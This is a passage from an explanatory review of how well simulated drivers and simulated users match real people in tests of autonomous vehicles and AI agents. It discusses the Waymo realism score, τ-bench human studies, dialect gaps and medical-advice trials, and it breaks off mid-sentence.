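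### What the score leaves out

The program records only whether a road user collided during a run, not how often or how badly. If the real driver didn't collide, the collision score is roughly the share of the 32 runs without a collision. Cornelisse tested this by copying recorded trajectories 32 times and inserting artificial collisions. One collision in every run cut the total score from 0.82 to 0.57, a drop equal to the collision score's weight of 0.25. Making a car collide at every time step of a single run barely changed the total.

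This also makes the score almost useless for checking crash rates. If a simulated driver crashes in one run out of 10,000, the total falls by about 0.25 × 0.0001, or 0.000025, which is less than a tenth of the standard error that Ahmadi and colleagues report. A simulator with one crash in a million runs would get nearly the same score, although the crash rates estimated with the two simulators could differ by a factor of a hundred.

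Errors in the recordings cause a different problem. Cornelisse sampled 5,000 training scenes and found a collision in 4.2 per cent of the trajectories and a departure from the road in 16.3 per cent. Lu and colleagues report a similar figure for departures in the logs, about 17 per cent. These were ordinary drives, so nearly all the collisions must be tracking errors, but a simulator still gains points by reproducing them. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which sensor noise made a human driver's car appear to hit the edge of the road. Models that often hit the edge could score higher in that scene than models that learned to avoid it.

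To see how much this matters, Cornelisse marked every collision and road departure in the recorded trajectories as absent. The error-free trajectories scored 0.72, which would rank 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. The ranking is only indicative, because Cornelisse used training scenes and the leaderboard uses test scenes. Background traffic that never makes a mistake should lose some points, since real drivers do crash, but most of the points in this experiment depended on errors made by the tracking software rather than by drivers.

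Wang, Xiang and colleagues developed a method for correcting simulated traffic that reduced collisions, but they found a scene in which plainly odd behaviour scored higher than the corrected version. In the recording, a car slows down, probably for something outside the sensors' view, and disappears from the data after about four seconds. In the fine-tuned CAT-K model's simulation, the car also slowed, then stopped in the middle of a clear road. With the correction, the car drove on, but the score fell from 0.612 to 0.510.

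Across their test scenes, the correction lowered CAT-K's realism score from 0.765 to 0.719. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between copying the log and behaving sensibly. That explains the scene with the stopped car, but probably not the whole drop. Some of the corrected cars may also have moved less like real ones, since the distance from the recorded path to the closest simulated one grew from 1.99 to 3.34 metres and the combined score for the four motion features fell from 0.459 to 0.342.

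### Crashes and other rare events

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also counted abnormal events among all the moving road users in a scene, whereas the official realism score covers only selected road users. They left out stationary vehicles because the recorded outlines of parked cars sometimes overlap, which a program would count as a crash. Besides SMART and CAT-K, they tested GUMP, a generative model of motion, and R1Sim, which adds reinforcement learning.

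| Traffic | Moving road users that collide | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a traffic-light violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real logs | 0.56% | 5.2% | 20.7% |
| GUMP | 4.06% | 36.3% | 32.7% |
| SMART | 3.13% | 15.1% | 38.8% |
| R1Sim | 3.36% | 15.5% | 36.6% |
| CAT-K | 3.41% | 15.7% | 36.5% |
| CAT-K with the correction | 2.46% | 10.8% | 26.6% |

Road users in the uncorrected simulators collided about six to seven times as often as those in the logs. A developer who checked only SMART's speeds and distances to the nearest road user would have missed the excess collisions, because both distributions were close to the real ones. On a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical, speeds scored 0.011 and distances 0.006.

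The collision figures for the logs measure how many false alarms the counting method produces on real traffic. They can't be real accident rates, because one street scene in twenty would then contain a crash within nine seconds. Some of the simulators' collisions may be false alarms too. The traffic-light column needs similar care, because it includes cars that stay stopped at a green light as well as cars that run a red one.

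Accident records are a better standard for crashes. *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses them to test a simulator called NeuralNDE, which learns from recorded trajectories how vehicles respond to one another. When a conflict develops, a "conflict critic" determines whether it may go ahead, and a "safety mapping network" replaces unsafe movements with safe ones. Yan and colleagues compared the rate, type and severity of simulated crashes with real crash data, and did the same for near misses. They also checked ordinary behaviour such as speeds, distances and giving way. The simulator accurately reproduced the statistics for both dangerous and ordinary driving.

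This is much stronger evidence about rare events than a realism score is. But Yan and colleagues designed the two extra components to make dangerous events as frequent as they are in reality, so agreement on the overall crash rate mainly shows that the adjustment worked. It is weaker evidence that the network has learned how people get into crashes, or that the rate would stay correct around a vehicle that drives differently from those in the data.

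### Are the recordings themselves realistic?

The realism score is based on the assumption that the Waymo recordings accurately show how people drive. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) checked the recordings against independent data. The data came from a helicopter that followed driverless robotaxis around Phoenix in January 2023 and filmed the surrounding traffic from 500 feet. The team estimated the error in the resulting trajectories by manually timing vehicles as they passed 40 marked points. They then compared how vehicles in the two datasets pulled away from a traffic light, braked to a stop behind another car, and changed lanes.

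All three comparisons showed differences. Robotaxis in Phoenix that pulled away behind a human driver did so about two seconds after that driver, a shorter interval than any in the Waymo data. Five of 38 braking episodes were very improbable given how vehicles brake in the Waymo data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains too few short gaps and sharp decelerations, so models fitted to it may understate the variability and risk of real driving. One likely cause is the way Waymo's software estimates a vehicle's position. It uses laser scans from before and after each moment, which can smooth out sudden braking.

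The evidence is weaker for human drivers, whom simulated traffic is mostly meant to represent. The clearest differences involve robotaxis, but changes in software or location could explain them, because Waymo recorded its scenes before 2021 and in several cities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. The Phoenix samples are also small, with seven cases of a robotaxi starting to move and 13 lane changes. The significance test for braking treats 29,450 pairings of Phoenix and Waymo episodes as separate observations, although they include only 38 Phoenix episodes. This makes the result look more certain than it is.

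When one human driver pulled away behind another, the intervals in the two datasets did not differ significantly. However, Zhang and colleagues found longer intervals in the Waymo data than in a 2005 study of three American intersections. The second car in the queue followed after 2.89 seconds on average, compared with 2.31 seconds in the older study, and the same was true at all the other positions they tested. This fits the idea that the Waymo dataset makes drivers look too cautious, but the studies cover different intersections and the older one dates from well before the Waymo recordings.

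Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis that found 71.7 per cent of traffic light states unknown or missing in the raw dataset. These gaps may explain some of the apparent violations in a fifth of the real scenes, and they make any score for obeying signals less reliable.

### Merging, giving way and crossing

Researchers can also test for particular habits people show when they interact. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this for three learned models in *Beyond RMSE*, named after root-mean-square error, a common measure of the distance between predicted and actual positions. They first identified three habits in recordings of motorway traffic. When two vehicles approach a merging point, their speeds and positions largely determine which goes first. Drivers on the motorway sometimes change lanes to make room for someone joining, and also to avoid a conflict with a vehicle ahead.

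All three models reproduced the order of merging. They reproduced both kinds of lane change less well, to varying degrees, and often failed to leave an adequate gap when changing lanes. So a model can have a small average position error and still not reproduce the courteous driving that lets traffic merge smoothly. Merging among such simulated drivers might be harder for a test vehicle than merging on a real motorway.

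In the challenge's early results, simulated road users also fell clearly short of real ones in how they interacted with one another. The winning entry in 2023 almost matched the real logs on turning acceleration, scoring 0.481 against 0.489, but it scored 0.383 against 0.485 on distance to the nearest object and 0.893 against 1 on collisions.

The challenge provides less information about pedestrians. Entrants must simulate them, but Montali and colleagues break the results down by feature, not by type of road user, so it may not be obvious if a simulator handles cars well but pedestrians badly. The measures of time to collision and red-light running apply only to vehicles. Researchers have tested models built specifically for crossing more directly, with mixed results. The evidence-accumulation model that researchers reused for yielding cars did worse than a simpler one.

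### When the vehicle departs from the recording

All of these comparisons use situations that occurred. Testers need simulated traffic mainly for situations that haven't occurred, because a new driving system will eventually act differently from the recorded vehicle. After that, testers can't tell from the log what the people nearby would have done.

Suppose a recording shows one car following another, both at a steady 15 m/s. A tester simulates the scene with a new planner driving the front car, and the planner brakes. The following driver starts braking half a second later in one simulator and a second and a half later in another. Nobody braked in the recording, so both simulators may reproduce it perfectly and get the same realism score, and the recording can't be used to tell which reaction time is right. But the driver who reacts later travels 15 metres further before braking, which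 could decide whether the cars collide.

Measuring the distance from the recorded path doesn't help either. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a simulated driver who gets into a dangerous situation should deal with it, and that swerving back to the recorded path may be quite unrealistic.

The rules of the Waymo challenge address part of the problem. Entrants must keep the model of the surrounding traffic separate from the model that drives the recording vehicle, so that a developer could later put a different driving system in that vehicle. But entrants supply both models for the contest, and the program scores them on how closely they match the log, without measuring how the traffic responds to an unfamiliar planner. Montali and colleagues suggest testing future entries with planners that the entrants do not control. This would show whether the traffic still behaves plausibly, but the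 log would no longer provide the correct answer if the planner chose a different course.

For common manoeuvres, researchers can find other recordings in which the front car did brake and compare the range of human responses with the simulated ones. This works less well when a planner creeps through a junction or stops where people rarely stop, because few recordings will match. Researchers can then stage the situation on a test track or in a driving simulator and observe how people respond. The participants would need to know as much about the vehicle as people on the street do, since drivers and pedestrians may treat a car differently if they recognise it as automated.

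## What happens when real people take the simulated user's place?

Simulator bias is the gap between a result measured with simulated people and the result with real ones. When real people replace the simulated user and nothing else changes, a systematic difference in the agent's success rate is an estimate of that bias.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant read a task instruction beside a chat window and played the customer until they typed a stop command. Three separate groups each covered all 165 τ-bench tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 throughout.

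With people, the agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. That 14-point gap is the largest of many comparisons, and a typical simulator inflated the result by less. The agent did worse with four models that other teams had trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role, and one of the four did sometimes introduce itself as the customer service agent.

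The figure for human participants may itself be somewhat high. The team had GPT-5 review the participants' conversations and kept only those in which the person had followed the instructions and answered a survey carefully. This removed careless work, but it probably also removed some people who had misread the task, and the agent would have failed more often with them.

### How the simulated users behaved

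The team compared people and models on four dimensions of behaviour:

- **Communication style** includes the length of messages and their politeness.
- **Information pattern** is how much the user reveals and how early.
- **Clarification** covers questions, doubts and pushback.
- **Error reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

A program counts each habit by matching words and patterns. If a habit's rate is $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, its score is

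$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. People used three words or fewer in 29.0 per cent of their turns and GPT-4o in 1.0 per cent, which gives a score of 7. Each dimension's score, $D_1$ to $D_4$, is the average of the scores for its habits.

The User-Sim Index combines these with two other measures:

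$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the typical gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the model, on tasks of similar difficulty. Eval is how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when the team compared the groups of participants with one another. Models did especially badly on communication style, where the best scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

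The difference in style shows in a retail task where a customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent didn't find the account at first. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. In an airline task where the agent had opened the wrong booking, the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and asked for help. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples don't show how common it is.

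Other comparisons also found simulated users to be wordy and polite. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or a course of study with an AI assistant. They compared these with 1,856 conversations in which GPT models played the user.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
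| Length of a user's turn, in tokens (word fragments) | 37 | 178 |
| Polite in tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

People talked with assistants from several companies and worked on 79 tasks, while the simulated users talked only with GPT models and had 22 tasks. To check whether the choice of assistant mattered, Wang, Geng and colleagues compared the human conversations with GPT to those with other models. Politeness and promises hardly differed between the two. The choice of tasks could still have had some effect, but it is unlikely to explain such large differences between people and simulated users. Simulated users did resemble people in usually covering the whole plan broadly before refining parts of it.

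The simulated users that behave most realistically don't always give the most accurate success rates. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people, but it scored only 26.4 on communication style and 60.3 on the whole index. DeepSeek-V3.1, which led the index, had a larger calibration error of 0.119. These differences in calibration error are small, and some may be due to chance. Each group of participants held one conversation per task, and the researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels, with an average of about 33 tasks per level. With so few conversations, even two identical groups of people would have success rates several percentage points apart at each level.

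The same team also tried to make a simulated user more lifelike by changing its prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. Some habits moved towards those of people, but others moved away:

| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
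| Words used in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Most of the drop in the index came from error reaction, which fell from 73.6 to 50.1. That score depends on rare events. If the share of emotional messages falls from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent, the score for that habit drops from 100 to 70, yet in 50 conversations the difference is only a few messages. The program also counts emotional words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The rise in calibration error is therefore more worrying than the fall in the index, although it too comes from only 50 tasks.

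### Calibration error, level by level

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar experiment with fewer tasks and a more varied group of people. Their agent ran on GPT-4o. To measure the difficulty of τ-bench's retail tasks, they ran each one five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They picked three tasks at each possible success rate, from zero to five successes out of five, 18 in total. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of these tasks.

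The agent succeeded in 45.2 per cent of conversations with US participants. To see how well the simulated results matched at each level of difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues computed

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\bigr|$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. On the tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of US participants, so the gap is 30.8 points. On the tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, it succeeded with 39.0 per cent, so the gap is 60 − 39 = 21 points. Each level holds about a sixth of the conversations, so these two gaps add about 5.1 and 3.5 points to the total. The calibration error over all six levels was 15.1 points.

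Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make an agent look worse than it is on the hardest tasks and better than it is on moderately difficult ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* describes simulated users as an "easy mode" that inflates success. The two accounts overlap, since both include simulated users making an agent look better than it is.

Because the 18 tasks are spread evenly over the six levels, the simulated success rate is exactly 50 per cent. That is 4.8 points above the rate with US participants, so on average the simulated users flattered the agent here too. Let $O$ be the sum of the overestimates across the six levels and $U$ the sum of the underestimates. If the levels have equal weight,

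$$O + U = 6 \times 15.1 = 90.6, \qquad O - U = 6 \times 4.8 = 28.8$$

which gives $O \approx 59.7$ and $U \approx 30.9$. The lowest level accounts for 30.8 points of underestimate by itself. At the other five levels, then, the simulated users overestimated the agent's success or got it about right. At the lowest level the simulated success rate was zero, so any error there had to be an underestimate.

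Some of that underestimate is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. An agent that completes a task 30 per cent of the time on average will still fail it five times in a row with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. A set of tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times will therefore include some where it was unlucky, and it will do better on those next time even if the customer is the same model with the same prompt. Similarly, the agent will have been lucky on some of the tasks it completed five times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates, so this luck affected the calibration error. Fresh simulated runs on the chosen tasks would have removed this effect.

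In another experiment, Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly and ran the 18 tasks again. Eleven tasks moved to a different level, which they take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But if an agent has an even chance of completing a task, two sets of five runs will put the task at different levels about three times out of four, even with the same prompt. To separate the prompt's effect from chance, they would need a second set of runs with the original prompt.

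Regression to the mean cannot explain the result at the 60 per cent level. The agent averaged 67.8 per cent over all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so regression would tend to raise success on these tasks slightly. With people as the customers, success fell to 39.0 per cent. This is better evidence that the simulated customers made the agent look too good, though it comes from only three tasks.

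The selection of tasks also helps to explain why the main findings differ. The whole retail set averages 67.8 per cent, so it has more easy tasks than the balanced sample of 18. The simulated users were too generous at the easier levels, so a test that uses every task, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* did, will mostly show inflation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also sorted the tasks by the agent's average success with all 31 simulators, which reduces the effect of luck in any one model's runs.

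Its results do contain errors in the other direction. GPT-3.5-turbo had a calibration error of 0.339, or about 34 points, but no simulator raised the overall success rate by more than 14 points. The agent must therefore have done worse with GPT-3.5-turbo than with people on at least some levels.

The studies used agents from different generations, and a stronger agent may gain more or less from a cooperative customer. Neither team had people talk with a second agent, so the size of this effect is unknown. The instructions also differed, because Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality traits and gave every customer an email address to open with. Their 18 tasks included the Yusuf Rossi task about the keyboard and thermostat, with the customer renamed "User b63". This customer would give an email address if the agent asked for one, and the agent passed four of the five simulated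 runs.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24 per cent. For the failures with simulated users, the figures were 40 and 49 per cent. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would therefore work mainly on the agent's mistakes and might overlook its trouble with vague or incomplete requests.

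Which model played the customer also affected the score. Over all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5.

### Dialect, age and country

An average over all participants can hide large differences between them. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and divided both groups by age. In the other three countries, they recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

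| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two US groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at about 19 points, but only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

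For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average success rate of 50 per cent was almost exactly right. The calibration error was still 11.7 points, because errors at different levels of difficulty cancelled out only in the average. For AAVE speakers, the simulated average was more than 10 points too high. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would estimate its overall success fairly well for Standard American English speakers but overestimate it for AAVE speakers.

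The reason the agent did worse with AAVE speakers is less clear. It more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item (39.0 per cent of tasks, against 25.2 per cent), which is consistent with misunderstanding the dialect. But the researchers chose participants by race and by how participants described their everyday English, and people may write differently to a shop's chatbot. To find out whether the dialect itself caused the errors, researchers would need to compare how the agent handles the same request written in both varieties.

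Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a typical first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, but this did not reliably help. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans. They re-sorted the tasks into levels after each change, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Did the customer think it worked?

The success rates so far come from τ-bench's automatic check of the database and the agent's messages. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, participants also said whether the agent had completed their task, and their answers were only weakly related to the automatic result. They considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that passed.

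Correct refusals may explain part of the mismatch. If a customer asks for something the shop's policy forbids, the right outcome is often no change to the database. The program passed 81 per cent of the conversations in which participants said policy had prevented the task. Faults in the benchmark's answer keys may explain some of the rest.

The participants' judgement isn't a perfect standard either. A customer may leave satisfied because the agent says it has exchanged the keyboard, then find when the parcel arrives that the agent ordered the wrong one. The automatic check can catch such an error immediately. But it doesn't measure whether the conversation was tiresome, and participants rated efficiency and overall quality almost the same in conversations that passed and those that failed.

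A language model can't simply fill in the survey for them either. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale. It also overrated the agent's overall performance by 18 per cent of the scale, but rated task success slightly too low.

### Ratings of tutors and writing assistants

Simulated users may be useful for comparing assistants even if they get the absolute scores wrong. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine AI assistants. The workers got help with a mathematics problem or with writing a document, such as an email or a blog post, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

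For each activity, Dou and colleagues sorted the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty level or document type. They compared the two sets of ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the groups in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With a plain prompt that had the model reason before writing, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulated user received a profile of how a particular person behaved. The profile also cut the average tutoring message from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for real people. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, and a human one cost $5 or $6.

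Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulated user was meant to reproduce, an advantage that a new test would lack. They also tried several kinds of profile and reported the best for each activity. For documents, a simple instruction about message length worked as well as the full profile, with a correlation of 0.71.

The correlation also depends heavily on what the simulated users are meant to compare:

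| Comparison, with the best profile | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The figures for individual conversations are low partly because people differ so much. When two people happened to use the same assistant on the same mathematics problem, their ratings differed by more than one point 56 per cent of the time. In about a third of these pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't.

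The figure of 0.37 is more of a problem for anyone choosing among good writing assistants. People gave seven of the nine assistants almost identical average ratings, between 8.45 and 8.82. The simulated users identified the two weaker assistants but couldn't put the other seven in the right order. Pearson's correlation, which also takes account of the size of the differences, was 0.93. For the nine tutors, the plain prompt without a profile gave an even better ranking, at 0.97, though with so few tutors the difference from 0.88 means little.

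Some of the disagreement remains even with real users. When GPT-4o rated the real people's conversations, its ratings correlated with their own at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Replacing the people with simulated users lowered the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, so simulation reduced agreement more in document writing, where the user supplies most of the ideas.

### Medical advice

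The widest gap between people and simulated users appeared in a trial of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

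When the models received the full description themselves, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than the control group. Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment in 300 conversations, with a language model playing the patient.

| | Model alone | People using a model | Simulated patients using a model |
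|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | 57.3% |

The simulated patients' accuracy also failed to predict which situations people would find difficult. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting people's accuracy in each situation from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated accuracy is 10 points higher, human accuracy is 10 points higher too. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing a course of action. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, essentially no relationship. The slopes are uncertain because each line is fitted to only ten situations, but they would have been much higher if the simulated patients had reproduced people's difficulties well.

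Information was lost at two points in the human conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of all conversations, but many participants then left it out of their final answer. A language model playing the patient is less likely to lose information at either point, because it writes long, complete messages and has enough medical knowledge to recognise a good suggestion. This may also be why the gap between simulated and real users is wider here than in τ-bench, where the agent makes the final change to the database and the customer only has to confirm it.

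The simulated patients were also too uniform. Each of the 30 combinations of situation and model was run ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Real people varied, and small differences in their wording could change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. If a simulated patient describes its symptoms in much the same way each time, ten runs may not produce the dangerous reply.

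### The goal is assigned

In nearly all of these experiments, the participants were pursuing somebody else's goal. Some in τ-bench role-played returning an air purifier they had never bought, and some in the medical trial role-played having a severe headache. Dou and colleagues came closest to real use because their workers chose their own problem or topic and could write about something that mattered to them, although they were still doing it for pay.

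This could understate or overstate how well the agent would do with real customers. A participant can misread an instruction or forget its second half, and some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on users may have begun that way. A real customer who wants a new keyboard and a new thermostat may explain it badly but is unlikely to misunderstand what they want. However, participants have a written page with the relevant details and their second choices, while real customers may have to look for the order number and may not know what they would accept instead until the agent tells them what is in stock.

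Participants also lose nothing if the agent refuses a refund, so they have less reason to argue, get angry or come back the next day. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their written cases leave out the urgency and stress of being ill. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully because they can feel them, or less clearly because they are frightened.

The 63.6 per cent in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* is the agent's success rate with people playing customers, and its success rate with actual customers could be higher or lower. Recorded conversations come from people with their own goals, but those people were talking to a different agent from the one being tested.

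## Do simulated users react as real users did in recorded conversations?

Recorded conversations show how people using a chatbot for their own purposes reacted when it misread a request, made a mistake or told them they were wrong. In the next-turn test, a tester cuts off one of these conversations just before a user's message, has the simulator write that message, and compares the result with what the real person wrote.

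*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) explains that a next-turn test holds fixed the conversation so far, the other party's behaviour and the person speaking, so the simulated user and the real user react to the same conversation. In the τ-bench experiments, by contrast, a simulated customer who writes long messages gets different answers from the agent than the human participant does, so after a few turns the two are reacting to different conversations.

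The recorded reply is only one of many the person might have sent. Someone who hears that a keyboard is out of stock may ask for another model, complain or leave. Testers therefore label replies by type and compare how often each type occurs across many conversations. For the same reason, Waymo's realism score is based on 32 continuations of each scene. Those continuations run long enough for a simulated driver's errors to build up, whereas a next-turn test stops after one message.

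The test therefore doesn't measure how a simulated user opens a conversation or whether it remembers its second request five turns later. It also gives the simulator the real person's earlier messages to imitate, but a simulated user working from a written role has no such messages.

A chat log, like a traffic log, can't be used as an answer key once the system under test behaves differently from the one recorded. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed sessions in which people had built web apps, games and other things with an AI agent. They point out that when a new agent takes over, the original session doesn't determine the right user reply at every turn. For example, a user who complained about a broken button has no reason to complain to an agent whose button works.

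### Comparing typical behaviour

Most comparisons with chat logs measure how simulated users behave on average. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey and colleagues (2026) had language models write the user's second message in conversations from WildChat, a large public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and compared its style with that of the real message. Among other measures, they calculated correlations between labels, such as sentiment, for the simulated and real messages. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, cites the paper and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* as evidence that simulated users are wordier and more cooperative than people and less likely to leave the conversation.

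*MIMESIS* (2026) applies the next-turn test to 880 messages from 128 people and scores the four dimensions of behaviour used in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, including communication style and reaction to errors. Gemini-3.8-Flash averaged 79.7 out of 100, and a smaller model trained to simulate users averaged 80.1. Researchers have also run next-turn tests on sales conversations.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared whole conversations by real users with whole conversations by simulated ones. They selected about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, covering 16 subjects from cybersecurity to song writing. A language model summarised the user's task in each, for example creating a résumé for an accounts assistant position. Seven simulated users then pursued the same tasks in new conversations with GPT-4o-mini.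 Some had only the generic persona "a human user", while others had a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

Liu and colleagues compared the conversations on eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, language and errors. For labelled behaviour such as feedback, they used total variation distance, the share of labels that would have to change for the simulated mix to match the real one.

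| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Distance from real feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.0 | 150 | – |
| UserLM, trained on WildChat | 7.4 | 90 | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 7.0 | 418 | 45.4% |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 4.3 | 309 | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 5.0 | 659 | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.2, task-specific persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 27.3% |

The simulated users generally gave more positive feedback than real users and revealed more about their supposed relationships and plans. Their requests also differed. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly wanted the chatbot to write or edit text, while GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, often asked how to improve a résumé. Liu and colleagues conclude that testing with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are, although they did not measure how often the chatbot succeeded.

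Some of the differences come from the set-up. The real users had talked to other assistants, and a one-line summary leaves out details those users had. The program also rejected any UserLM message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which helps explain UserLM's low word count. Every simulated conversation had to last four to ten turns, so the turn counts are weak evidence of when a simulated user would otherwise end the conversation.

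A simulator can match people's overall behaviour without matching how that behaviour varies from subject to subject. UserLM's overall mix of emotions was closer to people's (a distance of 3.0 per cent) than that of GPT-5.2 with a generic persona (5.2 per cent). But people express more sadness when writing songs than when inventing brand names, and UserLM matched such differences less well, with an average correlation with people of 0.47 across the 16 subjects, compared with 0.68 for GPT-5.2.

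### Pushback after a challenge

Huang used the next-turn test to find out whether simulated users behave differently when the assistant does. The test covers WildChat conversations in which the user stated a position and the assistant explicitly challenged or endorsed it. A language model labelled the next message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the original position. The main sample has 855 challenges and 922 endorsements, each with a real and a simulated reply.

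The stance gap $D$ compares how much pushback changes between the two situations:

$$\Delta = P(\text{pushback}\mid\text{challenge}) - P(\text{pushback}\mid\text{endorsement}), \qquad D = \Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}$$

Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1 per cent of both. So

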